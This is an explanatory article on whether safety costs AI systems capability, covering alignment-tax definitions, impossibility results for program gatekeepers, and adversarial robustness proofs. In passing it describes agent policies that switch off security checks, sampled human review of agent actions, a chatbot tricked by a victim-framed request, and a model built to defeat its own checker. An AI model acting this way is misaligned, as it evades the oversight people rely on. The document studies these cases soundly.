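# Fundamental and Incidental Trade-offs Between Safety and Capability

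## What makes a trade-off fundamental or incidental

Developers who make an AI system safer often find that it has become worse at something else. This is a trade-off, where the available options offer more of one good thing only with less of another. Some trade-offs are fundamental, which means that no method can remove them under stated conditions, such as the task, the data and the definition of each goal. Others are incidental and disappear when someone improves the method, data, model size or measurement without changing the goals. Researchers have argued over which kind they face in at least four areas: adversarial robustness against accuracy, competing definitions of fairness, helpfulness against harmlessness, and the forgetting of old skills during new training.

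Most of the systems in these disputes are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, which is called pre-training. They then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to give it particular skills or habits, such as refusing dangerous requests. They compare models using benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score.

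In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models that knew little about weapons-relevant biology by removing text on the subject before pre-training. Their simplest filter removed every document containing two or more words from a list of suspect terms, about 8 per cent of the collection. The resulting models knew much less of the dangerous material and did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge outside biology, everyday reasoning and text comprehension. If they had done worse, the trade-off could have been fundamental, because everyday reasoning somehow depends on the removed knowledge and no filter would help, or incidental, because the word list discarded good text along with bad. For the last phase of training, the researchers also tried a finer filter, in which a classifier reviewed the documents that the word list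 had caught. This reduced the share of text removed in that phase from 9.4 to 5 per cent.

### Frontiers and dominated options

The scores of four invented models, on a scale from 0 to 100, help to make the idea of a trade-off exact.

| Model | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 75 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 85 |
| D | 60 | 65 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Model B dominates Model D because it is both safer and more capable, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose D. Models A, B and C form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other available option beats on one goal without losing on the other. Moving from B to A gains 15 points of safety but loses 20 points of capability. A team that uses D can improve both scores by switching to B, so only teams already on the frontier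 have to trade one for the other.

Now suppose that another laboratory releases model E, which scores 92 for safety and 88 for capability. E dominates all four earlier models, so the frontier shrinks to a single point. Anyone choosing before E arrived faced a real trade-off between A, B and C, but it depended on which models were available, and no one could have told from the table whether a model like E was possible. Raising safety from 92 to 97 may again reduce capability, in which case E has moved the frontier outwards without eliminating the trade-off.

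*ManagerBench* (2025), which tests how language models weigh success at a task against harm to people, provides a similar example. Most models either accepted the harm or became too cautious to be useful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better on both goals with unlimited reasoning tokens than with a fixed allowance, though it still fell far short of ideal performance. The version with the fixed allowance was therefore a dominated option on these two goals. However, longer reasoning takes time and money, so if price counts as a third goal, both versions may belong on the frontier.

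### What stays fixed, and why it matters

Whether a trade-off is fundamental depends on what is held fixed. Almost every loss is unavoidable when the model is given and the deadline is next week, but few may be if researchers have ten years to pursue the same goals. A claim that safety must reduce capability is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the task, the data, the model size, the computing power, and what "safety" and "capability" mean.

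The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* sorts conflicts between values by what causes them. A true dilemma comes from the values themselves, as when Antigone, in the Greek tragedy, cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. A dilemma in practice comes from limits on current technology, time and money. The report's example is the tension between making algorithms accurate and making them understandable to people, which newer methods had begun to ease. In a false dilemma, people have overlooked an existing option or do not yet have to choose.

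Fundamental and incidental trade-offs call for different remedies. Research cannot remove a fundamental trade-off, so people have to decide whether to accept the loss it involves and who should bear it. The Nuffield Foundation report recommends public deliberation for these decisions and cautions against relying on cost-benefit analysis alone, because the numbers can hide disputed value judgements. When the trade-off is incidental, people can also hold the technology back and invest in research until it serves both goals. A developer who mistakes an incidental trade-off for a fundamental one may release an unsafe product that another year of work would have fixed, while one who makes the opposite mistake spends that year looking for a solution that cannot exist.

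### Where a loss can come from

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs learn from examples, offers a way to separate the causes of a loss. Take a classifier and consider four error rates, each of them an average over all the cases that the classifier might meet. R₀ is the lowest rate that any classifier could reach. R₁ is the lowest rate within the type and size of model that the developer has chosen. R₂ is the rate of whichever model of that type best fits the available training examples, and R₃ is the rate of the model that the training algorithm actually delivers. Then:

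R₃ = R₀ + (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂)

The first term, R₀, is the Bayes error, which *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) separates from the error that a learner adds. The three brackets are the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, as in *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017). *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a similar three-part division but calls the error from limited data "statistical error". If the four rates are 2, 5, 9 and 12 per cent, then a restricted choice of model accounts for 3 points of error, limited data for 4 and imperfect training for 3, and no method can remove the remaining 2. The terms interact. A wider choice of models lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error, because a flexible model may fit chance patterns in the training examples.

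To find where a safety property reduces capability, one can compute this sum twice, once for ordinary models and once for models that must also meet the safety requirement. Any of the terms may differ, so there are six possible sources of the loss.

Whether a trade-off is fundamental depends first on how the goals are defined. If "capable" includes answering detailed questions about dangerous virology, and "safe" means being unable to answer them, no method will deliver both. In the filtering experiment, that part of the loss was intended, although the same knowledge has legitimate uses in medicine. A definition can also assume a trade-off before anyone has tested for it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as the phenomenon that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance".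 Under that definition, a safety tax of zero is contradictory, so no experiment could find one. A neutral definition, such as the capability a safe system gives up compared with one built without that aim, leaves the size of the loss open.

The data distribution, meaning the pattern of cases that occur, also affects R₀. If two patients have identical test results and only one is ill, no classifier that sees only the results can label both correctly. If the classifier must never miss an ill patient, it will also flag the healthy one, regardless of the model or how many past cases it has learned from. The hospital can avoid this trade-off only by changing the conditions, for example by ordering another test.

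The other four sources are more open to improvement. There may be enough data to learn a task but not enough to learn the task and the safety requirement together. The model may be too small, or of the wrong type, to represent a solution that meets both. Even if a solution exists, finding it or running it may take more computation than the developer has available; Gemini's fixed allowance of reasoning tokens is a mild case. Finally, the training method may damage one skill while teaching another, even though the model could learn the second without losing the first. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a method that restricts safety training to changes meant to preserve general abilities. It outperformed earlier methods on seven safety benchmarks, with almost no loss on seven benchmarks of general capability. *A Closer Look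 at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) likewise concludes that the limits of training methods caused a loss that others had suspected was inevitable.

Measurement error is a seventh source, and the loss it produces is only apparent. An automatic marker that looks for the answer in the first line of a reply will mark down a model that opens with a warning, even if the answer that follows is right. O'Brien and colleagues found another flaw in a widely used multiple-choice test of dangerous biology knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, whereas blind guessing would score 25. A model that had learned this trick but knew no biology would look dangerous, and its developers might keep removing harmless biology to lower the score. To guard against such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other language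 models had guessed correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868 questions. They also tested the models in a format that does not show the choices together.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

One system that achieves two goals at once, or a proof that such a system could exist, refutes the claim that no system can achieve both. This existence proof applies only to the conditions it meets. The filtering experiment, for example, counts against the view that a model of that size must lose unrelated skills when it loses dangerous knowledge, but it cannot show that every other safety property can be achieved without that loss.

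Failure to find such a system proves much less. *ManagerBench* concluded that no current model balanced its two goals, but that finding covers only the models of 2025. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how easy it is to conclude too much. A chatbot refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy, yet it described the usual tactics to a user who claimed to be the likely victim. Anyone can use the second wording, but Mattsson and colleagues point out that this doesn't force the chatbot to help both kinds of user or neither, because there might be other advice that helps the victim and is of no use to the bully. Repeated failure is some evidence of a fundamental trade-off when many capable groups have tried very different methods, but showing that no such advice can exist requires a theorem.

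A theorem can prove that a trade-off is inevitable wherever its assumptions hold. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists trade-offs as one of five classes of impossibility theorem. Under Arrow's theorem, a famous example of this class, no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Two results about checking AI systems show that a theorem's assumptions matter as much as its conclusion.

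Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides whether each may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action. He proves that no rulebook whose approvals rest on machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. A program's safety can depend on an arbitrarily hard question. For example, one of his programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem when he wrote, is true. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must therefore leave some safe ones unapproved, which is a real trade-off between safety and usefulness.

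The trade-off is fundamental only if programs can run forever. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can check every program, although some checks take about as long as the limit. The theorem also concerns the worst case. After running simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical", but does not estimate how often a real gatekeeper would fail.

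In a related proof, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) show in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no program can decide, for every possible AI model, whether its outputs will always be acceptable. If such a checker existed, one could construct a model that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. But a developer only needs to build one model that passes. Melo and colleagues propose taking a model that always finishes its computation, passing each output to a judge program, and replacing any output the judge rejects with one approved in advance. The result is safe by construction, provided that the judge is right, but the judge uses computing time and the substitute outputs may lower accuracy. The impossibility therefore depends on requiring the checker to work for every model. Without that requirement,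 safety is possible with some loss of performance, which further research might reduce.

Some theory only looks like a proof of impossibility. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the usual reasoning about flexible models implies that some neural networks in practical use are so large that learning should be impossible. This reasoning does not prove that learning is impossible, because it gives only an upper limit on the error. For example, a guarantee that the error rate will stay below 300 per cent is worthless, but the actual rate could still be low.

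Experiments also need a matched baseline, which is a comparison model with the same architecture, size, data and compute but without the safety training or other safety measure. Suppose that the makers of model E used ten times as much data as the makers of A to D. E would still be a counterexample to the claim that no model can score above 90 for safety and 85 for capability. But it would not show that the safety property does not reduce capability, because an ordinary model trained on the same tenfold data might reach 95 for capability, and the safety property would then have reduced the score by 7 points. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their models from scratch with one architecture, 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text. The filter had removed some documents, so they repeated a little of the remaining text to bring the filtered models up to the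 same total.

Training from scratch is too expensive for most researchers who study large models, so they often have to construct a substitute for a model without safety training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of how much safety reduces capability in different languages, the researchers altered the weights of four safety-trained models to disable refusals while leaving most other abilities intact. The altered models have still been through safety training, however. If that training harmed other skills in ways unconnected with refusal, the harm is probably present in both versions, and comparing them will not reveal it.

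## General arguments that safety must cost capability, and that it need not

The simplest argument that safety must reduce capability treats safety as a constraint. A policy is a complete rule for what a system does in every situation it may meet. Let Π be the set of all policies that a developer could build, S the safe policies among them, and U(π) the capability score of a policy π. Every policy in S is also in Π, so the best score in S cannot exceed the best score in Π:

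max U(π) for π in S ≤ max U(π) for π in Π

The gap between the two sides is the cost of the constraint, and it can never be negative.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to repair faults in its software. The company scores each of the agent's four possible policies by the number of faults repaired in a week.

| Policy | Score | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the live database at once | 100 | No |
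| Switch off slow security checks | 96 | No |
| Back up the database before each change | 92 | Yes |
| Ask an engineer before each change | 60 | Yes |

The best policy scores 100 but sometimes destroys customers' records. The best safe policy scores 92, so requiring safety lowers the best achievable score by 8 points, and no training method can recover them. Now suppose the company also subtracts the time it spends restoring lost records and cleaning up after break-ins, which lowers the two unsafe scores to 90 and 85. The policy with backups, at 92, is then the best of all four, and requiring safety loses no points. The same is true whenever the best policy is already safe, so the inequality alone does not determine whether there is any loss.

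A forum post, *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, makes the stronger claim that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. The post presents this as probably true under fairly weak assumptions but does not prove it. The claim is most plausible for open-ended goals such as profit, where an agent with more methods to choose from can usually gain a little more. It is least plausible for goals with a ceiling, such as sorting a list, which a harmless program can already do perfectly.

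The constraint argument is also about the best policies anyone could build, which developers rarely have. Like the team that used model D, developers may be able to improve both safety and capability, even if the best safe policy scores below the best unsafe one.

### Safety measures that work like dials

Another argument is that tightening many safety measures reduces capability. Suppose, for example, an agent can take 1,000 actions an hour and a human reviewer can check 50. If the reviewer must approve every action, the agent slows to 50 an hour. If the reviewer checks one action in 20, the agent can run at full speed, but 950 actions an hour go unchecked. Limits on an agent's money or internet access involve a similar trade-off, because the same resources help it with its task and increase the damage it could do. Testing before release also takes staff and computing power away from other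 work. Some testing improves the product anyway, so the trade-off begins only where further tests add nothing but safety.

*SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, compares positions on such a dial by dividing the gain in quality since the start by the accumulated drift away from aligned behaviour. If a strict setting gains 12 points with 0.3 units of drift and a loose one gains 15 with 0.5, the ratios are 40 and 30. The strict setting gains more per unit of drift but less in total. The ratio is undefined when drift is zero, so it cannot describe a method that improves quality without any drift.

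The level of safety can vary by task. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposes reserving expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1 per cent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If such an agent costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1 per cent of tasks, the average cost per task rises by 19 per cent. Using it for every task would raise the cost by 1,900 per cent. The saving depends on recognising dangerous tasks in advance, and a task that looks routine may be dangerous.

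### How the cost came to be called a tax

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) compares two projects to build a very advanced AI with the same ideas and similar computing power. One aims for an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people want, and works carefully enough to have more than a 25 per cent chance of success. The other takes every possible shortcut. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50 per cent or two years longer, whichever was less, because it would have to build extra parts for monitoring, test for longer and wait for human reviewers. One of his analogies was NASA, which had written almost faultless code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. His prediction was about development time, and the delay could occur even if alignment were easy in theory.

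Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He distinguished two responses, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term summarises. People can get the tax paid by persuading individual developers to pay it or by coordinating so that whole groups do. They can also reduce it by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Reducing the tax to zero is possible only if the trade-off is incidental.

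Researchers then began to measure the tax on particular models. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a prompt, a text placed before the user's request, to make models more helpful, honest and harmless. They found little or no alignment tax on large models, even when the task was to write working Python functions. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so this result does not cover safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a narrow definition that does:

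tax = benchmark score of the pre-trained model − benchmark score after safety training

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the burdens of alignment more broadly in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, had cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as GPT-3 itself. Aligning GPT-3 had taken about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly distinguishes performance, cost and date.

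Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If an aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned model, its tax is 100 per cent. If no amount of extra computation lets it match the unaligned model, the tax is infinite.

### Whether the tax can be negative

Some researchers regard alignment as itself a capability. A model that can write excellent code but ignores its instructions is of little use, so training it to do what people want makes it both more aligned and more capable. The main example in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. RLHF made leading models less toxic and better at their tasks, and the major developers adopted it because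 they needed it to compete. Leike reports that people on average preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, but that comparison did not account for safety restrictions that might lead a model to refuse legitimate requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) also reports models that were both very helpful and much less harmful.

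*The case for a negative alignment tax* also draws on a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65 per cent disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive goals. This is weak evidence for a negative tax, because someone who expects a large positive tax could also reject so strong a statement.

Critics reply that a developer could always train for usefulness alone. The same people could compare the same model's answers but be told to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, and the resulting model should be at least as useful as one also trained for safety. On this view, the lowest possible alignment tax is zero, and markovial and Dakara likewise describe "No Tax" as the best case in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term.

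Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. Suppose that a pre-trained model scores 40 for usefulness, 80 after training for helpfulness alone, and 77 after training for helpfulness and safety together. The tax is −37 points relative to the pre-trained model, but 3 points relative to the model trained for helpfulness alone. Those who report a negative tax usually measure capability by how much ordinary users get from the model, and compare the trained model with one that had neither kind of training. Those who say the tax cannot be negative measure how well a system could achieve a given goal, including a harmful one, and compare it with the best system that the same resources could have produced without the safety requirement.

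Safety research may still lead to methods that make models more capable. Supporters of the negative tax point to training that rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. If the method helps, a developer who cares only about usefulness will adopt it too, which raises the baseline for measuring the tax. Supporters can accept this, because they want methods that developers will use out of self-interest. But a negative tax on today's assistants does not show that a safe version of a far more powerful system would be easier to build than a dangerous one.

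### A tax that changes with capability

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses one kind of curve to describe both the idea that alignment can be "solved" and the idea that it is a tax that never ends. The curve shows how much investment in safety a technology needs at each level of capability. For some problems, the curve flattens once somebody finds a solution. For example, builders who have learned to use fire-resistant materials can keep using them in much larger buildings. For other problems, the curve keeps rising, as in computer security, where each new kind of system gives attackers new openings.

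Most problems have something of both. Suppose that making a technology safe requires $1 billion of research once, plus 2 per cent of whatever developers have spent on capability. If C is the total spent on capability, in billions of dollars, then:

tax = 1/C + 0.02

The tax is 102 per cent when C is 1, 12 per cent when C is 10 and 2.1 per cent when C is 1,000. Someone who looks only at the early stage sees a large problem to solve, while someone who looks only at the late stage sees a small, permanent tax.

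Cotton-Barratt expects most such curves to have a peak. A weak technology needs little protection, and a mature one needs only the routine measures that earlier research has identified. In between, developers must do the research and apply the measures at the same time. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to do this, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the permanent tax is. For AI, he places the peak in the period when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, that is, somewhat better than people at most intellectual work. No measurement yet supports or refutes this judgement about future systems.

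The constraint argument is consistent with this. A commenter on *There’s probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* suggests that every agent below some level of capability is essentially safe. Below that level, the best policy is already safe, so the constraint doesn't reduce capability. Above it, more and more agents are dangerous, so the constraint excludes more options.

Spending on research can also lower the curve. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* compares alignment with solar power, whose cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. A high tax may be affordable if it applies to only a small amount of work. In Leike's example, AI systems do the alignment research for a new model, and this research costs 1 per cent as much as developing the model. A tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that to only 11 per cent.

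### Four questions that separate the views

The views lead to different expectations about whether any system achieves both goals, whether a theorem's assumptions hold, whether the loss of capability shrinks with more data and larger models, and whether the safety goal is correctly defined.

A system that is both safe and capable does not refute the constraint argument, because an unsafe one might be more capable. People on both sides can therefore accept the same result and keep their views, unless they agree beforehand what level of capability or which comparison model would decide the question.

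*The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a theorem that, in highly capable models, the weight changes that most increase capability generally reduce safety. Its proof sketch assumes that capability comes from learning broad patterns, while safety consists of sharp, arbitrary exceptions that this learning erodes. That may be true of a list of forbidden chemicals, but "do not deceive people" is itself a broad pattern, which a more capable model might learn better. The paper also calculates that perfectly safe policies become vanishingly rare as systems grow more expressive, from 1 in 16 to 1 in 65,536 in its small examples. This would matter if developers picked policies at random. But programmers easily write programs that add correctly, even though these are also vanishingly rare among all possible programs.

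Whether the loss shrinks with scale is an empirical question. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, assumes that the effort needed to meet a fixed safety target grows as N^α, where N is a measure of capability such as the number of weights. Canale compares this effort with a budget proportional to N. If α is 0.5, a model 100 times larger needs 10 times the effort, so safety's share of the budget falls to a tenth of what it was. If α is 1.5, the larger model needs 1,000 times the effort, and the share rises tenfold.

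In a pilot study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Canale estimated α at −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify. The first two figures support the view that the tax shrinks, but the slopes rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale also proves that, if the total effort is a sum of such power laws, estimates from small models will be too low for large ones, because the fastest-growing problem accounts for more and more of the total. He makes no claim about the leading AI systems.

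The answer to each of these questions can change with the definition of safety. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three ideals: performing tasks reliably, exercising good social judgement and avoiding an AI takeover. Progress on one often undermines another, so a lower score on one test may reflect a gain in another kind of safety. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) applies the term "tax" to side effects within a model's values, as when training it to care less about power shifts its other values. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The result still depends on what counts as safe. A model can tell a parent which garden berries are toxic and still be safe if the developer's goal is to avoid helping poisoners, but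 not if the developer defines safety as refusing every question about poison.

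## Adversarial robustness and accuracy: an impossibility proof and the answer to it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of an elephant that a network labels correctly, but confidently labels as a clock after an attacker makes small changes that a person might dismiss as a harmless flaw in the image.

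Researchers usually limit the attacker by a number ε (epsilon), the most by which any single value in the input may change. In a photograph, the values are the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. A common limit for small photographs is 0.031, about 8 of the 255 steps in which computers store brightness. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the attacker has made the worst allowed change. It can never exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker may also leave an input alone. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the relationship as a sum:

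robust error = standard error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes.

Adversarial training is one of the most reliable defences. At each step, the training program searches for the allowed change that most increases the network's error on each example, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on these altered examples. The search makes training much slower. One might still expect standard accuracy to rise, because the altered examples serve as extra data and a good classifier should ignore such small changes anyway. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found such a benefit mainly when they had few training examples. With the full training sets, standard accuracy usually fell. They obtained these results on CIFAR-10,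 a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the same type of network throughout:

| ε | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

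Mixing unaltered examples back into training did not remove the loss. At 8/255, a half-and-half mixture raised standard accuracy from 79.6 to 84.7 per cent but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9 to 37.6 per cent. The table cannot show whether the task, the amount of data or the training method caused the loss. Tsipras and colleagues therefore constructed a task for which they could prove that the task itself was the cause.

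### A task that forces a choice

In this task, a classifier must predict a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from a list of numbers called features. The first feature is strong and equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. But the noise in the weak features is independent, so most of it cancels out when the classifier averages them. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 1/√d, or 0.01. It has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Averaging is more than 99 per cent accurate whenever η is at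 least 3/√d.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. If the label is −1, the attacker adds 0.06. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the opposite label, so the averaging classifier is right only 0.1 per cent of the time. Each change is tiny compared with the noise in a single feature, but all 10,000 push the average in the same direction. The attacker cannot reverse the strong feature, because 0.06 is too little to turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack.

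A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature and do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. If a classifier's standard error is at most δ (delta), then against an attacker with ε of at least 2η:

robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

The proof compares cases that look identical to the classifier. Call a case truthful if the strong feature matches the label, and misleading if it does not. The strong feature is +1 and the weak features lean negative in both an unaltered misleading case with the label −1 and an attacked truthful case with the label +1. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

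Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered truthful cases and b its error rate on unaltered misleading ones. Its standard error is pa + (1 − p)b. Under the attack, it classifies truthful cases correctly at rate b and misleading cases at rate a, so its accuracy is pb + (1 − p)a. Since p is at least one half, this accuracy is highest for a fixed standard error δ when every mistake is on misleading cases. Then a = 0 and b = δ/(1 − p), which gives the bound.

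With p = 0.95, misleading cases make up 5 per cent of the total. A classifier with a standard error of 1 per cent can be wrong about at most a fifth of them. Under attack it is therefore right about at most a fifth of the truthful cases, which is 19 per cent of the total. If the standard error is 4 per cent, the limit rises to four fifths of 95 per cent, or 76 per cent. At 5 per cent the limit is 95 per cent, and the bound is exact because the classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves it.

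The theorem applies to every classifier, including neural networks of any size. More data cannot help, because the proof assumes complete knowledge of the distribution. The trade-off is fundamental for this task as long as the strong feature is sometimes wrong and ε is at least 2η, but the theorem gives no limit for weaker attackers, whose ε is below 2η.

The proof does not settle whether photographs resemble the invented task, but Tsipras and colleagues offer some evidence from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained simple linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values, to tell fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only slightly correlated with the digit, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. This suggests that real images also contain weak features that help accuracy and that an attacker can reverse,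 though it does not show that a classifier needs them.

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example, without randomness in the labels. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε and label them alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a standard error of zero. But every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the attacker can always cause a mistake and the robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has an error of 50 per cent on both measures, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The trade-off arises because the classes are too close together for the size of the attack.

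### What follows when classes are far apart

This suggests a test for real data, which Yang and colleagues ran before concluding that training methods were at fault. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measure the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, the same measure that limits the attacker. For every training and test image in four collections, they found the nearest training image with a different label.

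| Collection | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In each collection, the smallest distance between images with different labels is more than twice ε. This is after Yang and colleagues removed a few very noisy images and a few that appeared under two labels. One SVHN picture was labeled both "one" and "five", and three photographs in Restricted ImageNet appeared both as cats and as dogs.

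They then prove that an r-separated distribution always has a classifier with perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against changes smaller than r. The classifier chooses the class nearest to the input. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's choice does not change. For CIFAR-10, an attack of 0.031 leaves an image at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

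The proof shows that the classifier exists but gives no practical way to find it. The rule requires the distance to every image that could ever belong to a class, and a developer has only a sample. To check that ordinary networks could represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained some on the test images as well as the training images. The network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 100 per cent standard accuracy and 99.99 per cent robust accuracy. Because the test images were used in training, this result doesn't measure performance on new images, but it shows that networks of this type can be both accurate and robust on the images used.

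The proof is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues because the classes in their task are not separated. The weak features are normally distributed, so they can take any value under either label, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Two inputs with different labels can therefore be arbitrarily close together. Both results are correct, and the disagreement is about whether the classes of real images are separated.

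### Separated samples and separated distributions

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires the whole distribution to be separated, while they measured only samples. They argue that any closer pairs of images must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets. They therefore expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on these test sets. They extend this conclusion to new images only on the assumption that the samples represent the distribution.

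The task that Tsipras and colleagues invented shows how much depends on this assumption. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the version with 10,000 weak features, two examples with opposite labels would nearly always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because there are so many noisy features. The chance that a given pair does not is about 3 in 10²¹, so the smallest distance between the classes in the whole sample would almost certainly exceed 4. That is more than 60 times the attacker's ε of 0.06, whereas the distance in CIFAR-10 is only about 7 times ε. A classifier that memorised the sample could be accurate and robust on it, but the theorem still rules this out on new examples.

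A sample can therefore have wide gaps even when the distribution has a fundamental trade-off. The calculation does not show that CIFAR-10 has such a trade-off, because the pixels of a photograph are not thousands of independent sources of noise.

Another approach is to calculate the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) does this for two-class problems by pairing examples with opposite labels. If the attacker can move both members of a pair to the same point, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Finding as many such pairs as possible gives the minimum error. Yang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the minimum is zero on standard image datasets at the usual values of ε. However, a calculation based on a dataset cannot detect overlap that appears only in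 the full distribution.

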